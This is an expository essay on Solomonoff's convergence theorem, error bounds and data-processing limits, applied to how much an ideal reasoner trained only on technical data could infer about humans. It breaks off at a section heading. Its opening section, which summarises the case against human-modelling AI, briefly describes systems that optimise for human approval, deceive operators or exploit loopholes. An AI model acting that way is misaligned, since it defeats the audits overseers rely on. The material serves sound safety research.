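# Solomonoff's Error Bound and How Much Evidence an Ideal Reasoner Needs to Learn About Humans

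## The question, and the concepts needed to state it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical idealization of learning from data. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts by a weighted vote among the programs that still fit. No physical computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for how much a perfect reasoner could learn from a given body of data. One question in AI safety needs such a standard. If an AI system sees only technical data, how much could even a perfect reasoner in its place work out about the people who made it?

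A restricted system trains on mathematics, physics and engineering, but not on novels, news or chat logs, so that it does not learn to model people. Its designers want to keep human facts from it. A human fact is a truth about human bodies, minds, languages or history that could have been otherwise. For example, humans have ten fingers but could have evolved to have eight. Mathematical truths such as 91 = 7 × 13 are not human facts.

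### Why keep an AI system ignorant of people

The best-known case for such systems is Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). It urged caution about designs for advanced AI that rely on human models, meaning learned models of what people prefer, approve of or think. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

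Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a powerful AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. The operators test it on invented city data, and the designs look good. How much this should reassure them depends on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good to people is decent evidence of a good design, because the system had no way to aim for their approval. If it does, it may have learned what wins approval, and where approval and quality differ, the inspection measures only approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject.

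Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two copies of the same coin toss share one bit, and two separate tosses share none. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgment used to audit them, so the audit is less independent. Leaving out human models does not completely solve this, because developers who reject strange designs, debug the system and try again are also slowly selecting for systems that fool them. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be much weaker.

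Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is bugs. A programming error that flips the sign of a system's objective would make a puzzle-solving system bad at puzzles, but it would make a system whose objective encodes human preferences pursue what people least want. A system that goes wrong can also deceive its operators, or find the loopholes they overlook, far more easily if it has a good psychological model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant give less weight to two further concerns, that detailed models of people might themselves be capable of suffering and that they might contain agents with goals of their own.

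They acknowledge drawbacks and did not intend their arguments to be decisive. It is hard to tell a machine what to do in a complicated domain without relying on its understanding of what people mean, and explicit objectives tend to leave out things that people care about. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks. It is not obvious how a superhuman theorem prover would lead to a better future. The separation is also incomplete, since a transit network is for human passengers and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer.

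The main counterargument is that avoiding human models means giving up much of people's oversight of a system's reasoning, and that this oversight might do more for safety than ignorance of people would. People can train a system on results alone, such as whether a proof checks, or they can also inspect and correct its reasoning. Those corrections carry a great deal of information about the people who give them, so a system that learns from them also learns about those people. Defenders of restricted systems reply that overseers may find it easier to detect whether a system is thinking about people at all than to tell innocent thinking about people from manipulative thinking. That seems a fair reply, but it depends on having inspection tools good enough to detect when a system is thinking about people.

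A strong enough reasoner might learn a good deal about people even without data about them, because people chose the problems and invented the notation it works with. Both sides mostly assume that such a system would stay ignorant of people. A well-known story, "That Alien Message", imagines reasoners who need very little data. How much a reasoner could learn this way is a quantitative question, and the concepts needed to state it come from probability and the theory of computation.

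### Evidence, updating and surprisal

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and it lands heads when tossed. That result has probability 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2 if it is fair, so it is twice as probable under the first hypothesis. This factor of two is one bit of evidence that the coin is double-headed. The factors from successive tosses multiply, so their bits add, and ten heads in a row give ten bits, a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

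Bayesian updating combines the evidence with what one believed beforehand by multiplying the prior odds by the factor. If the coin came from a bag in which one coin in a thousand is double-headed, the odds that it is double-headed start at 1 to 999. Ten heads multiply those odds by 1,024, which makes them 1,024 to 999, or close to even. Ten bits of evidence have cancelled about ten bits of initial improbability, and every further head doubles the odds.

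Surprisal is the same quantity from a predictor's point of view. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, one with probability 1/8 has three bits, and one that the predictor was sure of has zero. Each head therefore has a surprisal of one bit for someone who thinks the coin is fair, and zero for someone sure that it is double-headed. The evidence for one hypothesis over another is the difference between their total surprisals.

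With random data, that difference varies from toss to toss. Its long-run average is called the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). It is the average extra surprisal, in bits, from predicting with one distribution when another is true. If a coin lands heads three times in four, predicting with fair-coin probabilities averages about 0.19 bits more surprisal per toss than predicting with the true ones.

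### Programs as hypotheses

In Solomonoff's theory, the hypotheses are programs. Each program is a guess about the environment, written μ, which is the deterministic or random process that produces the data. A random environment is allowed as long as some program can compute its probabilities. Suppose the data so far are 010101. One program prints 01 over and over, and another prints 010101 and then only 1s. Both fit the data perfectly, so any preference between them has to come from the prior.

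The prior is based on a measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer. Three sequences, each a million binary digits long, illustrate the definition.

- A million zeros need only a loop and the number one million, which itself takes about 20 bits to write down.
- The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, yet a short program computes them, and almost the same program would compute a billion.
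- A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are too few short programs to go round: fewer than one such sequence in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

The phrase "a million coin flips" is short, but it does not specify a particular sequence of results. The process of tossing a fair coin has a very short program, though the particular results usually do not. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a similar example: the phrase "a random thousand digit number" fits a vast number of numbers, so it does not fully describe any of them.

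Conditional complexity, K(a|b), is the length of the shortest program that produces a when b is supplied as input. Suppose we have a record of a million coin flips and a second record with heads and tails swapped. Each record alone has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program given the first only has to swap the symbols to produce the second.

All these lengths depend on the reference machine, which is the universal computer or programming language used to measure them. Switching languages changes a complexity by at most the length of a translator between the two. Rathmanner and Hutter assume that this translator is short for natural programming languages, but they concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural".

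The universal prior gives each computable environment a weight of about 2 to the power of minus its complexity. Every computable environment therefore starts with a weight above zero, and each extra bit of complexity halves that weight. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits starts out 1,024 times as probable as one with a complexity of 110 bits. Ten bits of evidence for the more complex environment cancel this advantage, as the ten heads did for the double-headed coin.

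Put the universal prior into Bayesian updating and the result is the universal predictor, M. There is an equivalent and rather odd way to build it, which Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, use in their account of the theory. Feed a universal computer an endless series of fair coin tosses as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the sequence x. In symbols,

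$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

where U is the reference machine, |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out any with superfluous bits at the end. The probability that y comes next is then M(xy)/M(x).

In a toy case, only the two programs above fit 010101, and the repeating one is 10 bits long while the other is 13. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the predictor gives the next digit an 8/9 probability of being 0. If the next digit is 0, the longer program is ruled out.

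Gács and Vitányi give a more telling example, a sequence in which digits of pi alternate with random digits. The predictor's probability for the correct digit approaches 1 at the pi positions and 1/2 at the random ones, even though the predictor is never told which positions are which. However, M is incomputable. Vitányi notes this limitation in *A General System for Machine Learning* when describing the theory's central achievement, a single distribution that can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

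Ray Solomonoff outlined these ideas in a 1960 report. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) set them out at length, but with few rigorous results. The convergence theorem, which followed in 1978, shows that for every computable environment, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones is finite, with an upper bound proportional to the environment's complexity. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the complexity measure independently in 1963–64, and it carries his name although Solomonoff had it first. More recently, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor very close to M on average can still do far worse than M in particular environments.

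### Errors, identification and knowledge

People often conflate three questions about what an ideal reasoner could learn: how many errors it makes, how much data it needs to identify its environment, and whether it learns a particular fact. The answers can be very different.

In the sequence that mixes pi with random digits, half of all guesses at the random digits will be wrong, and no reasoner can do better. It is therefore more useful to compare a reasoner with a predictor that knows μ. We can measure the gap between their probabilities or the gap between their numbers of wrong guesses. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats these separately because a good limit on wrong guesses need not tightly limit the gap in probabilities. In a deterministic environment, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that wrong guesses total at most about 1.4 times the length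 in bits of any program that generates the sequence.

Identifying the environment can take far more data than predicting it well. Compare a fair coin with one that lands heads 51% of the time. If the coin is actually biased, each toss yields on average about 0.0003 bits of evidence for the bias, so ten bits take about 35,000 tosses. Over those tosses, a predictor that wrongly assumes a fair coin incurs only about ten bits of extra loss. The two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions, so they are hard to tell apart, and confusing them adds little error. In the extreme case, two programs agree on every digit up to the billionth, and until then no data can separate them and neither predicts better than the other.

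M only predicts, so we define its knowledge in terms of prediction. M knows a fact about humans if it gives a high probability to the right answer when the question comes up. This definition can include facts about the past, because Rathmanner and Hutter count past events that come to light only later as future observations. A predictor can know a fact in this sense without having identified its environment. If a thousand programs still fit the data and all of them imply that humans have ten fingers, M can predict that answer without determining which program is true.

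A system can also predict almost perfectly and still fail the test. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, considered a system that has answered algebra questions until its errors are small and is then suddenly asked about linguistics. Its accuracy does not carry over, because an environment that answers both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that answers only algebra, and the extra length allows many new errors. What a restricted system can learn about a human fact therefore depends on the mutual information between that fact and the system's technical data. If the mutual information is zero, better reasoning does not help, and the system could solve a million physics problems without changing its prior probability that humans have ten fingers.

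## Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem compares the universal predictor, M, with a hypothetical predictor that uses the environment's true probabilities, μ. M has to learn these probabilities from the data, so its total surprisal is higher on average. Even over an endless stream of data, the expected excess is at most K(μ) bits, where K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 1,000 bits, whether M has predicted a million digits or a trillion.

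Any fact about humans that affects the data is part of μ. If M learns that fact from the stream, the prediction errors it makes while learning count toward the total, which is at most K(μ) bits.

### The proof

We can write M as a weighted average. Take the probability ν(x) that each computable environment ν gives to the data x, multiply it by that environment's prior weight, and add up the results:

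$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

This agrees, up to a constant factor, with the definition based on feeding coin tosses to a universal computer, as Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) note in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. The factor adds a fixed number of bits to the limits below, and that number depends on the reference machine.

One of the environments in the sum is the true one, μ, and none of the other terms is negative. Therefore

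$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

For example, if K(μ) is 10, M gives any data at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the true environment gives them. Theorists call this property dominance. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter derives nearly all his results about such predictors from it.

Taking logarithms turns the inequality into one about surprisal:

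$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} \le K(\mu)$$

The left side is M's extra surprisal on the data x. It never exceeds K(μ) bits, on any data of any length.

Nothing so far requires μ to be the true environment, so any computable predictor could take its place. M's surprisal therefore exceeds that of any computable rival by at most the rival's complexity. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives both this guarantee and Solomonoff's for a generalized form of the theory. This guarantee holds on all data but is weak against a complex rival. Solomonoff's covers every rival, however complex, but is weak if the environment is complex. According to the paper, the environment may well be complex, since parts of it are inaccessible until the predictor observes them, and this possibility has long made people sceptical of Solomonoff induction.

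The next step spreads the extra surprisal over time. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the total extra surprisal is the sum of the extra surprisals at each step. Now average over the data that μ might produce. At each step, given the past, the average extra surprisal is the KL divergence between μ's prediction for the next symbol and M's. Writing dₜ for that divergence at step t, and E for the average over data from μ, we get

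$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}[d_t] = \mathbf{E}\left[\log_2\frac{\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)}{M(x_1\ldots x_n)}\right] \le K(\mu)$$

The bound is the same for every n, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the terms of the sum must shrink towards zero. M's predictions therefore converge to the true ones.

The argument works for any Bayesian mixture. If the data come from an environment with weight w, the mixture's total surprisal is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* uses this to explain how language models pick up a task from a few examples. Training minimizes a model's average surprisal at the next piece of text. If the training data come from many tasks, the best possible predictor is the mixture of those tasks, weighted by how often each occurs. Having to recognize a task that makes up 1/1,024 of the training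 data would then add at most ten bits of surprisal. Real models only approximate the mixture, so they do not have this guarantee.

The last step converts surprisal into errors in the probabilities themselves. Suppose the symbols are binary, the true probability of a 1 is y, and M's probability is z. Then

$$2(y-z)^2 \le d_t \ln 2$$

where the factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts bits to natural logarithms. To see why this holds, start with z equal to y, where both sides are zero, and move z away. The right side grows at the rate |z − y|/(z(1 − z)) and the left side at the rate 4|z − y|. Since z(1 − z) is never more than 1/4, the right side grows at least as fast. For a coin that lands heads three times in four and a predictor that assumes a fair one, the left side is 0.125 and the right side 0.131, so the inequality can be quite close.

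Summing over all steps gives the theorem in Solomonoff's binary form:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[(z_t-y_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) \approx 0.35\,K(\mu)$$

Many later papers add up the squared gaps for both symbols. In the binary case the gaps for 0 and 1 are the same size, so the sum doubles and the bound becomes K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ).

M's probabilities for the next digit being 0 and being 1 add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print the data so far and then nothing more. Solomonoff scaled them up to add to one. This can only lower M's surprisal, so the proof still works. Peter Gács later proved the theorem without the rescaling, though Solomonoff points out that the limit on total error is then much larger.

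### An example with four hypotheses

For example, suppose a predictor considers only four hypotheses about a source of binary digits: it always prints 0 (weight 1/2), it alternates 0 and 1 (weight 1/4), it repeats 011 (weight 1/8), or it tosses a fair coin for each digit (weight 1/8). If the source actually repeats 011, the predictor's total surprisal should never exceed three bits, because that hypothesis has weight 2⁻³.

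| Data so far | Always 0 | Alternates | Repeats 011 | Fair coin | Probability given to latest digit | Surprisal (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | – | – | 0 |
| 0 | 8/15 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 | 15/16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 01 | 0 | 8/13 | 4/13 | 1/13 | 13/30 | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 9/26 | 1.53 | 2.83 |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | 16/17 | 1/17 | 17/18 | 0.08 | 2.91 |
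| 01101 | 0 | 0 | 32/33 | 1/33 | 33/34 | 0.04 | 2.96 |

Most of the surprisal comes from the second and third digits, which rule out the two hypotheses that started with the most weight. After that, the fair coin is the only remaining alternative to the true hypothesis. Its weight roughly halves with every digit, and the total surprisal approaches three bits without reaching it.

Now suppose the source was the fair coin, and its first five digits were 01100. After 0110, the toy predictor gave 0 a probability of only 1/34, so its surprisal on the fifth digit was 5.1 bits. That is 4.1 bits more than a predictor using the coin's true probabilities would have had. The three-bit limit applies to the total over all the digits, however, and on the first four the toy predictor had only 2.9 bits of surprisal, compared with four for the other predictor. Over all five digits the totals are eight bits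 and five, so the difference is exactly three bits.

### Wrong guesses in a deterministic environment

In a deterministic environment, the theorem limits the number of mistakes M can make. If M always guesses the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability, then whenever it is wrong, it gave the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake adds at least one bit of surprisal. A predictor that knows the environment has no surprisal, so all of M's surprisal counts as extra, and the total is at most K(μ). Hutter concludes that M makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses. This limit applies to the actual sequence and not just on average, because a deterministic environment can produce only one sequence. The toy predictor in the table guesses wrong on the second and third digits, and its limit is three.

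For example, if the shortest program for the binary digits of pi is 500 bits long, M makes at most 500 wrong guesses over the infinite expansion. The looser limit of about 1.4 K(μ) in the previous section comes from a theorem that also covers noisy environments.

We can also add up the probabilities that M gives to wrong symbols, whether or not its best guess is right. Chernov and colleagues give an upper bound of K(μ) ln 2 for this sum. In the toy example, the bound is 2.08 and the sum over the infinite sequence is about 1.40.

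No predictor could do much better. Consider sequences that begin with k random bits and continue with zeros forever. A program can store the k bits and then print zeros, so each sequence has a complexity of at most k bits plus a small overhead. Any predictor makes k/2 mistakes on average on the random bits, and for any fixed rule of guessing, one of the 2ᵏ sequences makes all of the first k guesses wrong. So the limit of K(μ) is within a factor of about two of what any predictor can achieve on average, and it is almost exact in the worst case. Hutter also proves that no predictor can match a Bayesian mixture in every environment of its class and beat it in one.

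A similar example is a source that repeats one particular string of a million random bits forever. Its complexity is about a million bits. During the first pass M cannot do better than chance, so it makes about 500,000 wrong guesses, and its total surprisal is about a million bits. Suppose the hypothesis that the source repeats its first million digits starts out 30 bits less probable than the hypothesis that it goes on tossing a coin. Each matching digit on the second pass is one bit of evidence for repetition, so after about 30 digits the two hypotheses are equally probable, and soon afterwards M predicts almost perfectly.

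The sum of the squared gaps in this example also comes close to the theorem's limit of about 347,000. On the first pass, M gives each digit a probability of 1/2 when the true probability is 0 or 1, so each squared gap is 1/4 and the sum is about 250,000.

### Noisy environments

In a noisy environment, the theorem limits how often M's probabilities can be far from the true ones. If K(μ) is 1,000 and the symbols are binary, the squared differences between M's probability of a 1 and the true probability have an expected sum of at most 346.57. Each step where the difference exceeds 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 346.57/0.01, or about 34,657, however long the stream runs.

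Smaller gaps can persist for much longer. The expected number of steps on which M is off by more than 0.01 is at most about 3.5 million. A gap this small adds very little surprisal per step, as with the fair coin and the 51 percent coin, so it takes millions of steps to add up to 1,000 bits.

These limits are averages over the data that μ might produce, so an unlucky run can exceed them. Hutter notes that the probability of exceeding the limit on such steps by a factor of 100 is below 1 in 100. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) uses two hypotheses that show how a single run can differ from the average, a fair coin and a source that prints only 1s. If each has a weight of 1/2 and the fair coin is the true source, the expected sum of squared gaps is at most 0.35. But if the coin produces ten 1s in a row, the predictor becomes almost certain of the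 other source, and the squared gaps over those ten steps sum to nearly 2. This happens only once in 1,024 times, so it has little effect on the average.

The limit on extra surprisal has no such exceptions. If the eleventh toss gives the first 0, the predictor's total surprisal is 12 bits, against 11 for someone who knew that the coin was fair. The difference is one bit, which is exactly the limit for a weight of 1/2.

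### How much one observation can teach

M could not learn a million-bit environment from a few binary digits. Under a predictor's own probabilities, the expected surprisal of the next digit is at most one bit, and it equals one bit only when the predictor assigns 0 and 1 equal probability. On average, the digit provides no more information about the environment than that expected surprisal, and it provides less in a noisy environment because part of the surprisal comes from noise.

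A single digit can still rule out far more than half of the probability. In the toy example, the 0 that followed 0110 eliminated a hypothesis with 16/17 of the weight and had a surprisal of 5.1 bits. But the predictor had given that 0 a probability of only 1/34. A 1 would have had a surprisal of 0.04 bits, so the average over both possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, was about 0.19 bits. Similarly, a digit to which M gives a probability of one in a million has a surprisal of about 20 bits, but under M it would occur only about once in a million such cases.

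The total cannot go much above one bit per digit by luck either. The fair coin is one of the environments in M's weighted average, and it gives every sequence of n digits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. By the dominance inequality, M's total surprisal on n binary digits is at most n bits plus the complexity of the fair coin, which is a small constant. A digit that has 20 bits of surprisal must therefore come after a stretch of digits that had much less than one bit each. In the toy example, the constant is three bits, and the sequence 01100 reaches the limit exactly, with eight bits from five digits.

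Hence M must see about a million binary digits before its surprisal can add up to a million bits. This tells us little about how many digits M needs to learn any particular fact. One digit can decide between two hypotheses if one predicts a 0 and the other a 1, and few other hypotheses remain plausible.

Larger alphabets allow faster learning because each symbol can carry more information. The limit in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of symbols, so a byte, which has 256 possible values, can carry up to 8 bits. If the source of the repeated million-bit string sends its data in bytes, the first pass takes 125,000 symbols. M gets nearly all of them wrong, because its chance of guessing a random byte is 1 in 256, but it still makes far fewer mistakes than the roughly 500,000 it would make predicting the string bit by bit.

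Without further assumptions about the environment, the limit on mistakes stays at K(μ) for any alphabet. It does not fall to K(μ)/8 for bytes because, as Chernov and colleagues explain, an environment may use only two of the 256 symbols, and each symbol then carries at most one bit.

Hutter (2001), in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, proved the convergence theorem for alphabets of any finite size. Encoding each symbol in binary would not be enough, because the predictor must predict a whole symbol before it sees any of the bits. His proof sorts the symbols at each step into two groups, those to which μ gives a higher probability than M does and the rest. Treating each group as a single symbol reduces the problem to the binary inequality, and the sum of the squared differences between the two probabilities, over all symbols and steps, is again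 at most K(μ) ln 2. The 2013 paper on concentration extends the result to countably infinite alphabets.

### From better probabilities to better decisions

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that the 1978 theorem alone does not rule out M making infinitely many errors on average when the informed predictor makes only finitely many. Suppose the informed predictor's chance of error at step n were 1/n², and M's were 1/n. The informed predictor's expected number of errors would be finite because the terms 1/n² have a finite sum, but M's would be infinite. The squared differences between these probabilities would still have a finite sum, as the theorem requires.

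Hutter excluded it in a series of papers. Let E_μ be the expected number of wrong guesses by the predictor that knows μ, let E_M be the expected number for M, and write B for K(μ) ln 2. After any number of steps,

$$E_M - E_\mu \le B + \sqrt{4E_\mu B + B^2}$$

If the informed predictor makes no mistakes, the right side is 2B, which is where the factor of 1.4 comes from. If it makes many, the bound on M's extra mistakes grows roughly with the square root of the number the informed predictor makes. With K(μ) at 1,000, B is about 693. By the time the informed predictor has made a million mistakes, M has made at most about 53,000 more, or 5 percent. After 100 million, M has made at most about 527,000 more, or half a percent.

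The square root comes from steps where 0 and 1 are almost equally likely. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is 1/2 + ε, for a small ε, and M's probability is just below 1/2. M then guesses 0 where the informed predictor guesses 1, and its chance of error is higher by 2ε. The squared gap between the two probabilities is about ε². Since the squared gaps sum to at most B/2, this can happen on about n = B/(2ε²) steps, which adds 2εn = √(2Bn) mistakes. The informed predictor is wrong on nearly half of these steps, so n is about 2E_μ, and the number of extra mistakes is about √(4E_μB), the main term of the bound.

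Hutter used a family of such nearly fair coins to show that the bound is exact for some environments and weights. He also showed that, for any other predictor, there is an environment where its extra mistakes come to at least half the bound.

If the true probabilities stay away from 1/2, M does much better. Suppose that at every step one outcome has a true probability above 0.6. M's best guess can then differ from the informed one only on steps where M is off by more than 0.1. With K(μ) at 1,000, there are at most 34,657 such steps on average, even if the stream never ends.

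Some mistakes matter more than others. In Hutter's example, someone chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses. Sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain, and an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain. The umbrella is therefore the better choice whenever the probability of rain is above 12.5 percent, even if sunshine is more likely. Hutter proved in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the square-root bound holds for any losses between 0 and 1, with total expected loss in place of the number of mistakes. The proof assumes that the choices do not affect what happens next. Hutter's bound grows with the square root of the unavoidable loss, whereas an earlier bound by Merhav and Feder grew with the square root of the number of predictions. This makes Hutter's much tighter when a well-informed decision-maker would lose little.

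A gambling example illustrates how long learning can take. A dealer has two dice, one with two black faces and four white ones, and the other with four black and two white. The dealer chooses between them by a fixed rule, such as using the first die whenever the corresponding digit of pi is 7. Each bet costs $3, and a correct guess of the colour returns $5. Someone who knows the rule wins two times in three and makes an average profit of 33 cents a round. Hutter calculates that a gambler who bets according to M has a positive expected profit after at most 330 ln 2 (about 229) rounds per bit of K(μ). A rule with a complexity of 20 bits would take up to about 4,600 rounds.

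Each round's colour conveys far less than a bit about the dealer's rule, because the colours are mostly noise and the rule only shifts the odds. Hutter explains informally that the number of repetitions needed to detect a faint signal is proportional to the square of the ratio of noise to signal. Here the spread of outcomes is $5 and the average profit is a third of a dollar, a ratio of 15, so each bit of the rule takes roughly 225 rounds to learn. M can therefore need hundreds of observations for each bit it has to learn.

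### Where in the stream the errors fall

The theorem limits the total error, but the errors can come at any time. If the errors on individual digits decrease steadily, they must decrease faster than 1/n. Solomonoff inferred this rate without that condition, but the errors need not decrease steadily. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out that no useful guarantee is possible for M's accuracy at a particular step. For example, if a source prints a billion zeros and then a particular million random bits, M predicts the zeros almost perfectly and then gets about 500,000 of the random bits wrong. M's accuracy on the first billion digits gives no indication that these errors will follow. The theorem allows them because the complexity of the source includes the million random bits even before they are printed. Other theorems address how far the data already seen can lower the limit on future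 errors.

The theorem also covers the stream as a whole, and its guarantee can be much weaker for a chosen part. Suppose every digit appears twice, as in 001100001100. A very simple rule predicts the second digit of each pair perfectly, but the first digits can be anything, even a sequence that no computable process generates. Earlier work had shown that M's error on the copied digits tends to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that the sum of these errors can still be infinite. This sum grows extremely slowly, and the sum of the squared errors is always finite. However, their upper bound on the sum of squared errors is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern, and they do not know whether a better bound exists.

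One consequence concerns the old puzzle of whether the sun will always rise. After a long enough run of zeros, M gives a probability close to 1 that the zeros will continue forever. This can fail if other digits come between the zeros. For some sequences of intervening digits, the probability M gives to the next zero keeps growing, yet the product of all those probabilities is zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that any computable process produces such digits with probability zero, so the result has little bearing on a computable world.

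In a computable world, the errors on a chosen part of the stream are bounded, but the bound depends on the complexity of everything in the stream. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour films by looking at the video files. The rule is simple, but if the stream consists of films and their labels, K(μ) includes the enormous complexity of whatever process produces films, so Solomonoff's theorem allows an enormous number of errors on the labels. They prove a better bound for rules that a program can compute within a fixed time limit. It applies to the sum of the error probabilities after each is raised to a power slightly above one, and it grows only polynomially with the length of the rule's program.

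A question about people, put to a restricted system after years of technical data, is like one such label. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and M assigns the right answer a probability of 1/4. That adds two bits of surprisal, in an environment whose complexity may be millions of bits. The theorem doesn't determine whether M can predict the answer.

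## What technical data can reveal about the people behind them

If the data never include a question about people, M can meet Solomonoff's limit without learning anything about them.

### Two environments with the same technical data

Two environments could supply identical technical data for the first trillion digits, with the same physics, theorems and engineering tables, even though the people who produced the data have ten fingers in one and eight in the other. The two streams differ only after the trillionth digit, when someone asks how many fingers these people have.

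Suppose the shortest program for the ten-finger environment is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest for the eight-finger environment is 1,003. M's prior odds are therefore 8 to 1 in favour of ten fingers. Both environments produce the same digits, so each digit provides zero bits of evidence about which is true, and the odds are still 8 to 1 after a trillion digits. M's technical predictions still become almost perfect, because they don't depend on which environment is true.

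If these are the only plausible environments left when the question comes, M gives "ten" a probability of 8/9 and "eight" a probability of 1/9. Its surprisal is 0.17 bits if the answer is ten and 3.17 bits if it is eight. Both values are compatible with the theorem, which allows a total of about 1,000 bits. The same argument works for noisy environments, as long as both environments give the same probabilities to all the technical data.

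M gives ten fingers a higher probability solely because of its prior. If the complexities of the two answers differed by 20 bits, the odds would be about a million to one in favour of the simpler answer before any data arrived. If that answer were true, M would count as knowing the fact without having learned it from the data. The limits below apply to what the data can add to the prior.

A different learning method would not help. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives the example of an unknown function that assigns each whole number from 0 to 18 a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers. One is the obvious guess, that every number goes to itself, which sends 0 to 0. Another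 is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with the result replaced by its remainder after division by 19, which sends 0 to 9. A learner that has only the observations responds the same way whichever function is true, so any preference between them must come from a bias it already had.

Identical data are an extreme case. Different people would probably have produced at least slightly different technical data, and each difference can shift the odds. How much M can learn about a human fact therefore depends on how strongly the data depend on that fact.

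### Why computation cannot add information

Mutual information measures this dependence. Let F be the human fact and D the data. The uncertainty about F, written H(F), is the average surprisal that a reasoner expects when it learns the answer. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, this is one bit. H(F|D) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reasoner has seen the data. The mutual information is the difference:

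$$I(F;D) = H(F) - H(F|D)$$

All the probabilities here are the reasoner's own, before it sees the data.

Suppose a reasoner considers eight fingers and ten fingers equally likely. It believes that ten-fingered people would count in base ten with probability 0.9 and in base eight with probability 0.1, and that these probabilities are reversed for eight-fingered people. It then sees a table of numbers in base ten. The table is nine times as probable if the people who wrote it have ten fingers, so it provides 3.2 bits of evidence for ten over eight. The reasoner's uncertainty falls from one bit to 0.47 bits. A table in base eight would have reduced it by the same amount, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, here one bit, so the bits of evidence can be far greater.

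Now suppose the reasoner studies the table for a thousand years and develops an elaborate theory of its authors' anatomy. Let A be that theory, or anything else that the reasoner computes from D. The data-processing inequality states that A has no more mutual information with F than D has. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, prove it in four lines:

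$$\begin{aligned} I(F;A) &= H(F) - H(F|A) \\ &\le H(F) - H(F|A,D) \\ &= H(F) - H(F|D) \\ &= I(F;D) \end{aligned}$$

The inequality holds because extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average, so someone who has both A and D is at least as well informed as someone who has only A. The next line follows because the reasoner computed A from D, so A adds nothing for someone who already has D.

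This proof works for any procedure. The procedure can use random numbers, provided they are unrelated to F, and it can even be one that no computer could carry out, so the inequality applies to M. A reasoner with limited computing power can gain usable information by computing, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, but M has no such limits.

The proof assumes that F can influence A only through D. If a system's designers build information about humans into it, or its operators reveal some through the questions they ask, D has to include those sources too.

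Some processing destroys information. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that renaming outcomes one-to-one leaves mutual information unchanged, while merging outcomes can reduce it. If designers convert every number in a corpus to binary and keep no record of the original base, tables in base eight and base ten can no longer be told apart, and the 0.53 bits in the example are lost.

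### Levin's conservation law

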